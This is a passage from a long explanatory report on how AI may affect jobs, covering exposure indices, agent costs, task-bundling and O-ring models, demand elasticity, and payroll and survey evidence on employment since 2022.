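Better models could raise the other two factors as well. The exposure labels date from 2023, and the experiments used models from that period or earlier. In the earlier calculation for GDPval, an expert who checked every product saved 11% of their time with GPT-5 and would save 52% with a model whose products passed in 80% of cases. A 52% labour saving would be almost double Acemoglu's 27%.

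Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* contrasts the estimate with much larger forecasts by other academic economists and discusses the four ways AI can raise productivity in Acemoglu's model. AI can automate more tasks, make people better at the tasks they keep, improve machines in work that is already automated, and lead to new tasks and products. The 0.66% covers only the first two. A drug that AI helped to discover, for example, could be worth far more than the research time AI saved.

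Acemoglu thinks his 0.66% estimate may be too high because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains will have to come from work where the right decision depends on context and nobody can objectively measure success. AI has since become much better at long and difficult tasks, which weakens part of this argument. The point about measuring success has held up better, since models in METR's 2026 tests still struggled with work that a program can't check.

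### The Iceberg Index and the 11.7% figure

In *The Iceberg Index* (2025), Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and elsewhere estimated that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of the value of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. This figure measures technical ability, though it can look like a cost-effective share because both are measured in pay.

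The researchers started with 923 occupations and more than 32,000 skills, and collected over 13,000 AI tools from three sources, including the workflow platform Zapier. A language model read each tool's description and inferred which skills the tool could perform, and people reviewed the matches. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use some existing tool to perform relevant tasks. Each occupation gets a score based on how important, automatable and common its skills are, which the researchers convert into dollars using pay and employment data.

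Suppose an occupation has 100 workers who each earn $50,000, and AI tools cover skills that account for 12% of the value of the work. The index would then be $600,000 of exposed wages. That equals the pay of 12 workers, but the exposed skills may be spread across all 100, each of whom still does the other 88% of the job.

News headlines nevertheless reported that AI could already replace about 12% of American workers. Chopra and colleagues write that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects". They also did not test whether the tools do the work to a professional standard or compare the cost of using them with the cost of paying people, and any claim about replacement would need both. The index uses wages to weight skills, so $1.2 trillion is not an estimate of what employers could save.

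The 11.7% figure is also less well supported than the study's 2.2% figure for computing and technology occupations. Chopra and colleagues sorted states into three groups by their scores on this smaller index and again by their use of Claude, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. They did not run this check on the 11.7%. They describe the index as an upper bound in one respect, because it assumes that if AI can perform a skill in one occupation, it can perform that skill in others.

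### What agents cost in 2026

AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, so an agent's cost depends on how much text it reads and writes. For short office tasks, the cost is small. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran agents on each task three times and divided the total cost by the number of tasks an agent solved every time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.05 per run and $0.31 per task solved all three times, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.63 and $2.67. A billing clerk earning the median wage of about $24 an hour makes $0.31 in less than a minute and $2.67 in about seven minutes.

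If someone has to check the result, the check can cost more than the agent. Ten minutes of the clerk's time costs about $4. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that the best of 24 models still failed about one workplace task in forty, and it also recorded harmful mistakes such as emails sent to the wrong person. At that failure rate, a clerk who spent ten minutes checking each task would cost about $160 for every failure caught, so the checks would save money only if a failure cost more than that. Cost per task also varied about a hundredfold between models.

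*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) compared agents with people on longer office tasks. The agents were much cheaper and faster, but their work was not as good as that of junior employees. A firm that needs work as good as the employees' would have to add the cost of fixing the agents' output.

Lower prices per token are not reaching companies' bottom lines, according to McKinsey experts cited by Estrada (2026) in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills*. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, reported that Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for 2026 by April, and that an Nvidia vice president said computing cost their team far more than its staff did. These cases show that heavy users can spend a great deal, but not that AI costs more than a person for the same work, because nobody reported how much work the agents did, and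 the costs of an Nvidia team that develops AI are a poor guide to those of a billing office.

The cost may also rise with the difficulty of the task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord notes that METR's time horizons measure how long a task agents can finish but not how much it costs to run them. He finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the most capable agents is growing exponentially. Others dispute this, because the cost of AI relative to human pay does not appear to have risen at successive models' horizons.

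For work that a general-purpose agent can do with a firm's existing software, the large fixed cost behind the 23% has mostly disappeared. A business with one clerk can pay the same $2.67 per task as a bank. A firm that needs its own system still has to employ enough people in the job to recover the fixed cost. Svanberg and colleagues' cheapest version, with a small engineering team, costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. If it took over 40% of a billing clerk's job, it would save about $28,000 a year per clerk and break even at about six clerks. AI coding tools have probably reduced engineering costs since 2024, which would lower the break-even number.

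The 23% figure is probably too low for office work, but the 2026 benchmarks don't provide a better one because they price individual tasks without weighting them by the wages paid for each kind of work. Li and colleagues expect the share of work worth automating to be considerably larger once language models are included, but they calculated it only for vision.

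## From tasks to whole jobs

If AI can do 30% of a billing clerk's tasks to a professional standard and for less than the clerk costs, a firm with 100 such clerks can't necessarily do without 30 of them. Headlines about the Iceberg Index implied that it could, and many people assume the same when they read that a job is "30% exposed".

The inference depends on four premises:

- The tasks are separable, so AI can take over some of them without changing how well the clerk does the rest.
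- They are equally important, so it doesn't matter which 30% AI takes over.
- The list of tasks is fixed, so the job gains no new tasks and the firm doesn't reorganise it.
- Demand stays the same, so customers buy no more of the work when it gets cheaper.

If any of these is false, the firm may cut fewer than 30 jobs, or more.

### Tasks that depend on one another

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a kind of production in which one bad step spoils the whole product. An invoice with the right prices and the wrong address doesn't get paid. Kremer named the model after the O-ring, the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, arguing in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) that when a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps left to people become more valuable.

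Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a single worker's job this way, and Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the steps. The worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. The qualities multiply, so

output = (a × h / n)^n

where *a* is the worker's productivity. If a machine takes over *k* tasks and does each with quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks:

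output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a billing clerk works 40 hours a week, split equally among four tasks: checking invoices, resolving discrepancies, phoning customers and answering questions about rates. If ten hours' work on a task counts as a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, the clerk's output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software then takes over the invoices and checks them as well as the clerk did, the clerk has 13.3 hours for each remaining task. The quality of each rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.37.

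| Tasks automated | Clerk's hours on each remaining task | Output if software matches the clerk's old quality | Output if software is 80% as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.37 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.00 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 40 | 4.00 | 2.05 |
| 4 | None | 1.00 | 0.41 |

In the last column, the software is worse than the clerk was, but automating up to three tasks still raises output because the clerk does the remaining tasks better than before. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Software that only checked invoices would lower output only if its quality fell below 42% of the clerk's old quality. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

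The size of the gain depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time, which is hard to believe for many tasks. A phone call that lasts twice as long is rarely twice as good. If quality rose only with the square root of time, automating the first task would raise output to 1.54 instead of 2.37. If extra time added nothing, the clerk would have ten spare hours a week, and three clerks could do the work of four, as the simple inference predicts. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on strategy. The focus mechanism seems much more plausible for that lawyer than for a clerk who answers questions about rates.

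### When the last bottleneck falls

A bottleneck task is one that AI can't do and that limits the output of the whole job. In the O-ring model, the clerk's pay depends on the job having at least one bottleneck task.

Suppose each unit of weekly output is worth $1,500 to the firm, the clerk costs about $1,350 a week with benefits, and the software is free. Before automation, the clerk produces one unit a week, worth $1,500. Once software does three of the tasks as well as the clerk used to, output rises to 4 units. If the software can't do the fourth task at all, the firm would lose all 4 units without the clerk, who is now worth $6,000 a week.

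As the software gets better at the fourth task, the clerk's value to the firm falls gradually. When the software matches the clerk's old quality, the firm could produce 1 unit without the clerk, so the clerk adds 3 units, or $4,500. At three times the old quality, the clerk adds $1,500. At about 3.1 times, the clerk adds less than $1,350 and the firm does better without a clerk, so the whole job disappears at once. Gans writes that wages become less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may rise while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves.

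Firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than any earlier one. Imas gives the example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm would still need the worker if 19 other tasks remained, but would save the whole salary if none did. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure. But a reader commented on the essay that office workers will become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable.

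In Gans and Goldfarb's model, too, firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable, even when the technology improves smoothly. The share of tasks AI can do could therefore rise for years with little effect on employment. This result is theoretical, and employment could later fall gradually rather than suddenly, because firms adopt software at different times.

### Bundled work and the radiologists

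The O-ring model assumes that a firm can hand any task to a machine. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask how much it costs to separate the task from the rest of the job. In a weak bundle, separation costs little, so AI does its part alone, the worker's job gets narrower, and employment can fall if customers don't buy much more. In a strong bundle, separation costs a lot, so AI helps with part of the work and the worker still sells the whole service.

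Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay drawing on the same research, gives three reasons a bundle of tasks can be strong. First, customers' needs may be unpredictable. A Chinese customer service company kept its human agents because nobody could tell in advance which calls would be delicate, and switching between AI and people mid-call cost too much. Second, doing one task may make a person better at another. Third, when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to tell whose work caused a mistake, so clients want somebody who will answer for the whole document.

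The essay contrasts accountants, who interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits, with bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% risk of automation. Official projections now show employment of accountants growing 5% through 2034 and employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falling 6%. These projections aren't yet evidence that the bundle protects anyone. There is a longer record for travel agents, whose employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak because customers could easily book flights without them. The agents who remain plan more elaborate trips, and average earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

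Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the most popular example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now." Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that Hinton was not wrong about the technology, which is now part of everyday medical imaging. But the United States has a shortage of radiologists. According to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, more than 48% higher than in 2015.

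Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on things like supervising scans and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients. Demand for scans has grown that much before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans faster, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

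Law and insurance also protect radiologists. Most approved tools require a licensed physician to read the scan, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) objects to comparing radiology with other jobs because patients can't legally choose AI in place of a radiologist. A reader of Mousa's article commented that many radiologists now work remotely and have almost no contact with patients. Their bundle of tasks therefore looks weak, and rules probably protect them more than the mix of tasks does. The AI products were also limited, since most could detect only one kind of finding in one kind of image. Radiology shows that a highly exposed occupation can grow for a decade, but it is weak evidence about occupations that need no licence, such as billing clerks.

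### Expert and inexpert parts of a job

The premise that all tasks are equally important is wrong, and which tasks are automated affects pay as well as employment. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two occupations whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping but kept the work that needs training, such as solving problems. Stock and inventory clerks lost tasks like computing prices and were left with counting and stocking shelves.

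| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson's explanation is that workers in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the inexpert tasks, fewer people qualify and pay rises. Exposure scores would be similar for both kinds of clerk.

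To test this across 303 occupations, they compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared or appeared. They scored each task's expertise by the words in its description, on the theory that experts use rare words that occur mostly in their own field. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to have rising wages and falling employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks overall also lost employment, as the simple inference predicts, but their wages didn't fall.

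The word-based measure is crude. In lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), also titled *Expertise*, a musician's task of singing a cappella scores 11.25 and an air traffic controller's task of monitoring arriving and departing aircraft scores 4.15. But when averaged over whole occupations, the scores account for about half of the differences in wages between occupations in 2018. The explanation for changes in employment is less certain. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk got faster and employers needed no more bookkeeping than before.

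The theory predicts opposite effects on the billing clerk's job depending on which tasks AI takes over. If AI checks invoices and the clerk still resolves the difficult discrepancies, the job requires more skill and there are probably fewer clerks. If AI resolves the discrepancies and the clerk only feeds cheques into a machine, more people could do the job and pay would fall. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find that changes in the content of jobs produce large gains and losses in earnings. AI can therefore substantially reduce a worker's earnings even if their job title stays the same.

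### How much more customers would buy

The share of jobs lost also depends on elasticity, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls:

elasticity = percentage rise in quantity / percentage fall in price

If a 10% price cut leads customers to buy 15% more, the elasticity is 1.5. Economists usually write it with a minus sign, because price and quantity move in opposite directions.

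Suppose 100 clerks work for companies that sell billing services, and AI halves the labour needed for each invoice. If customers bought the same amount, 50 clerks would be enough. The table shows how many clerks the companies would need at different price elasticities of demand. In the middle column, the price also halves. In the last column, it falls by only a quarter, as it would if labour made up half the cost and the companies passed on the whole saving.

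| Elasticity | Clerks needed if the price halves | Clerks needed if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 77 |
| 2.5 | 283 | 103 |

Many accounts of AI and jobs, including Imas's, use the rule that employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1. This holds only if the price falls as fast as the labour needed. When labour is half the cost, the elasticity has to be about 2.4 to keep all 100 clerks. Jobs can therefore be lost in a case that looks good for workers, because the price also covers rent, software and profit margins.

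The larger the productivity gain, the more sales must grow to keep the same number of workers employed. Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." If the remaining 10% of a lawyer's work took the same time per client as before, each lawyer could serve ten times as many clients, and the profession would keep its size only if people bought ten times as much legal work. Lawyers could also spend the freed time on better work for the same clients, which again depends on whether extra time improves quality.

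Demand for a billing clerk's work is probably inelastic. Most firms send an invoice when they sell something, and cheaper invoicing doesn't give them more sales to invoice.

### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

In April 2026, OpenAI tried to build these considerations into a national estimate. Richmond describes the framework, which sorts 921 American occupations by whether AI could do much of the work, whether the work still needs a person, and whether demand would grow enough to make up for the labour saved. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

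| Group | Share of jobs | Exposure | Person needed? | Would demand grow enough? | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High | Weak need | No, or unclear | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Will reorganise | 24% | High | Yes | No | Lawyers, accountants, software developers |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High | Either | Possibly | Tutors, mental-health counsellors |
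| Less immediate change | 46% | Mostly low | Either | Either | Electricians, roofers |

Richmond states that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. The framework puts 42% of jobs, not just the 18%, in occupations that could shrink, because employment may also fall in the group that will reorganise. For example, a firm that still needs lawyers may need fewer of them.

The demand estimates are the weakest part of Richmond's analysis. Richmond had OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, read each occupation's description and guess how much more of its output people would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Richmond calls the answers rough indicators and says they are largely consistent with published research. But for teachers, the model estimated a demand elasticity of −0.3 to −0.45, while the published figure Richmond cites is −0.72. GPT-5.4 also judged which occupations need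 a person, but the version of this measure Richmond used leaves out customers' preference for dealing with people, even for customer service representatives.

OpenAI's examples don't fit the method well either. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, but OpenAI puts them in the group likely to reorganise, which is supposed to have less elastic demand. OpenAI also gives mental-health counsellors as an example of a job that could grow, although Richmond's method tends to give care occupations low elasticities.

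Richmond checked the groups against records of ChatGPT use at work. Recorded use covered 23.8% of working time in the high-risk group, 22.7% in the group that could grow, and 6.4% in the group with less immediate change. The records therefore support the split between exposed and unexposed jobs, which older scores already made, but they provide very little evidence on whether the framework can separate jobs that will shrink from jobs that will grow. Unemployment since early 2024 has risen most in the group with the least expected change.

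The framework's precise percentages deserve little confidence, because they depend on a language model's guesses about 921 markets.

### Agents that take over the whole workflow

Bottlenecks and bundles protect workers only as long as firms organise the work roughly as they do now. The case for larger job losses starts from the premise that firms will reorganise the work.

An agent that completes a series of connected steps saves more time than one that does the same steps one at a time. Suppose a person spends five minutes checking an agent's work after each of six steps, or half an hour in total. If the agent does all six steps and the person spends ten minutes checking only the final result, the checking time falls by two-thirds, although AI is doing the same tasks. Such chains are becoming more practical as agents become able to finish longer tasks.

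Learning across tasks has a similar effect. If checking invoices helps a billing clerk resolve discrepancies, the clerk may keep checking some invoices even when software could do it. *Workflows and Automation* concludes that when a group of tasks has strong links of this kind, automating the first few has little or no effect on output, because workers still do some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remainder has a larger effect. If this is right, small effects from today's partial automation are weak evidence that full automation would have small effects too.

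Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect the larger and probably longer-run effects of AI to come from reorganising production, including how firms define and design jobs. Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could have one person both talk to physicians and supervise the AI, or split these tasks between a senior doctor and a technical specialist. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans models why firms divide tasks into jobs as they do. When one worker passes a task to another, the second has to reconstruct what the first did, which makes splitting a job costly. Machines with standard interfaces lower that cost, so automation can lead firms to split jobs they used to keep whole.

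Garicano accepts much of this. In a July talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argued that unbundling threatens workers more than automation itself. If coordination gets cheaper, AI takes over more of each job and leaves workers only a small part. More people can do the remaining work, so pay falls, as Autor and Thompson's theory also predicts when expert tasks disappear.

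A firm may be able to eliminate a bottleneck task instead of automating it. Electric street lights, for example, removed the need for someone to light each lamp. Similarly, if customers' own software could query an invoice and a billing office's agent could correct it, most of the office's phone calls would stop. Imas describes "dark warehouses" that firms have designed from the start for machines to run.

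*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two scenarios. In the milder one, society's main problem is moving workers from old kinds of expertise to new ones. In the other, machines are so much better and cheaper than people that human expertise loses its economic value, and democracies have to remain stable without a labour market that gives most adults a decent income.

The best reply, from Silicon Continent, is that organisations need someone with the authority to settle conflicts, decide matters that contracts don't cover, and take the blame. An AI agent can't be sued, and the courts and licensing bodies that make people accountable took centuries to build. This is a good reason to expect most organisations to keep some people, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep many, because one accountant could sign off the work of a great many agents. How many people a firm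 needs for this is an empirical question, and exposure scores don't measure it.

Programming is a useful test because AI agents are especially good at it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity far more than software releases. If agents already handled the whole process of making software, the two increases would probably have been closer. The gap suggests that other steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it, still limit how much software gets released, though some of the extra code may have gone into improving existing products. Software companies now have the most reason to automate those steps.

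## AI in use and employment since 2022

The estimates above concern what AI could do. Researchers can also check what people use it for at work and what has happened to employment in the most exposed occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a score called observed exposure, which counts a task only if the company's records show people using Claude for it at work. Anthropic starts from O\*NET's task lists and calculates the score in four steps:

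1. It keeps only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 labels rate as exposed, either directly or with added software.
2. It counts a remaining task as covered if Claude's traffic contains enough work-related use of it.
3. It gives a covered task full weight if the use is fully automated, and half weight if people work through the task together with Claude.
4. It averages the results over the occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

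Suppose software built on Claude does work that used to fill 30% of a billing clerk's week, the clerk uses Claude as a helper for another 20%, and nobody uses Claude for the remaining 50%. Observed exposure counts the helper share at half weight, so it is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%.

The filter in the first step currently removes little, because tasks labeled unexposed in 2023 account for only 3% of recorded Claude use. It could matter more later, because if Claude took over a task that raters in early 2023 thought an LLM could not speed up, the task's observed exposure would still be zero.

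In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are within an LLM's theoretical reach according to the 2023 labels, while Claude covers 33%. Part of this gap comes from how coverage is defined. An occupation in which people used Claude for every task, but always as a helper, would score only 50%, and work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't count. The 94% also depends on how the labels are combined. Frank and colleagues count every occupation in the group equally and get an average 2023 score of 0.74.

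Some of the gap between estimated exposure and observed use is real. Under the 2023 labels, authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. The company suggests that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks slow adoption even where the model is good enough.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. A task passes the threshold once there is enough traffic about it, whether from a tenth of programmers or nearly all of them, so the 75% figure is not the share of programming that Claude does.

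Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with no coverage, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to pass the threshold, which does not mean that nobody in these jobs uses AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than workers with no coverage.

### Copilot conversations and a national survey

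Microsoft has a comparable measure, the AI applicability score. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for each occupation from 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot. The researchers identified the work activities in each conversation, assessed how successfully and how broadly AI handled them, and combined the results with data on which occupations involve those activities.

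Both measures start from the conversations of one company's users. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in August 2026, instead uses a national online survey of about 5,000 adults per round. Workers gave their occupation, saw the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for it, and picked the ones they do and the ones they regularly use generative AI for.

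In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but only about one occupation in six had a rate above 70%. The activity with the highest rate, reading documents to gather technical information, was at 61%.

Programmers rank high on both the survey and Anthropic's score, and 81% of them say they use generative AI. Only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers say they use it, although both occupations are near the top of Anthropic's ranking. The survey and the ranking could both be right. If a company sends customers' questions to software built on Claude, the work shows up in Claude's traffic, but the company's human agents would truthfully answer that they don't use AI. A survey of workers therefore misses some of the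 automation that matters most for their jobs. It also misses AI features that workers don't notice inside other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

They also checked how well older exposure scores predicted which occupations would use AI.

| Exposure score | Share of the differences in use between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% |
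| Eloundou and colleagues, zeta (full credit for tool-dependent tasks) | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, beta (half credit) | 40% |
| Webb | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, alpha (no credit) | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 1% |

Of Eloundou and colleagues' three scores, the one that fully counts tasks AI can do only with additional software predicts AI use ten times as well as the one that leaves those tasks out. This supports the argument that companies would build much of the missing software.

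The largest prediction errors were again in clerical work. Based on the zeta scores, 54% of receptionists were expected to use AI, but only 8% did. Bick and colleagues suspect that compliance rules, confidential data and weak incentives keep these workers from using it. Among construction equipment operators, 61% reported using AI, compared with a predicted 20%. Some of these gaps may be noise, because the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

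A worker's occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, so even a perfect occupation score would be of little use for predicting whether a particular worker uses it. Among people doing the same work, some use AI for many of their tasks and others for none. Bick and colleagues found signs that learning explains part of this difference. When a worker's use of AI on other tasks was 10 percentage points higher, for reasons related to the mix of tasks, their use on a given task was 5 to 7 points higher. If learning does play a part, adoption would keep rising for a while even if AI stopped improving.

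### What chat logs miss

A company's chat logs contain no information about people who don't use its product, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate from them. The number of chats about a task also depends on several things at once:

chats about a task = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose 100 people write reports, 60% of them use AI for this, and each user has one chat a week. Another 20 people debug code, 30% of them use AI for this, and each user has 20 chats a week. Debugging then produces 120 chats a week and report-writing only 60, although report-writers are twice as likely to use AI.

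The software that sorts chats into tasks also usually has no information about the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, the right O\*NET activity is researching topics in their field. From the text alone, the software may classify the chat as "analyze data", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages fell under editing written materials, an activity that O\*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a legal brief.

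Chat data are concentrated in a few general categories. Of 332 categories, the top ten account for 46% of use in the Claude data, 53% in the ChatGPT data and 61% in the Copilot data, but only 22% in the survey. The companies' data also differ from one another. The correlation between Claude's and Copilot's task shares is only 0.08, but their rank correlation is 0.62, so a few very large categories cause most of the disagreement.

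The survey also has weaknesses, since it relies on people's memories, covers only ten activities per occupation and recruits from a paid online panel. But it is a better source than chat logs for estimating how many workers in an occupation use AI. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chat logs, like those used in several employment studies, are probably inaccurate.

### Young workers in payroll records

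Most studies of AI and employment compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI before and after a date, usually ChatGPT's release. If highly exposed occupations did worse afterwards than the others, researchers treat the difference as a possible effect of AI. This works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI.

The best-known example is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into fifths by their 2023 beta scores. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

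Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers express this as a shortfall:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

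News reports often cite 16%, a figure from the November 2025 version of the same paper. It measures the relative fall after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms, using data to September 2025. The 16% and 19% figures come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the gap grew. By the newer method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the firm-adjusted estimates still show a relative fall but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

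A shortfall of this kind can also exaggerate the number of jobs lost. Of every 100 young workers in the ADP firms in 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. If AI caused four people to take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the numbers without AI would have been 55 and 43. AI would then have removed about 7% of the exposed jobs and no jobs overall. The measured shortfall would still be 19%, because each of those four people lowered the exposed count and raised the less exposed count.

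Two details make an AI explanation more plausible. Firms reduced exposed young workers' employment by hiring fewer of them, while fewer of these workers left their jobs. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more of this automated use. Use of Claude as a helper was not clearly related to young workers' employment, and was slightly positively related to that of workers over 40. The results on Claude use rely on sorting chats into occupations, so Bick and colleagues' criticism applies to them.

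In the researchers' main regression, young workers' employment grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but AI may not explain the whole gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9 points. It is hard to say which figure is better, because if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

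The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also smaller in national data, at about 2 points in the government's American Community Survey compared with about 13 in the ADP records. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. The gaps are similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP records. They differ more in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Companies that use ADP also tend to be large, and young people may have found similar jobs at smaller firms.

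### Signs of trouble before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, exposed occupations should have started doing worse after people began using chatbots. Frank and colleagues used state unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that workers in each of 22 broad occupation groups would claim benefits. The risk in exposed groups began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and then levelled off.

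They also followed graduates through 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to get highly exposed jobs, and this gap appeared before November 2022. Recent graduates were also getting fewer well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem than AI exposure.

Several other things changed at about the same time:

- The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand.
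- Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Job adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply.
- From the 2022 tax year, American firms had to spread the deduction for software development over five years, which raised the immediate cost of employing developers.

Frank and colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain the rise in unemployment risk linked to AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. The rise was large in their records, but it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently.

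Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different answer. They adjusted for an existing estimate of how strongly each occupation's employment reacts to interest rates, and their 18-point gap did not change. They acknowledge that the estimate may be a poor guide because it predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. The timing is better evidence for their view, since the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, even though interest rates had stopped rising and later fell. The gap also persists when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so neither over-hiring in technology nor the tax change can explain most of it.

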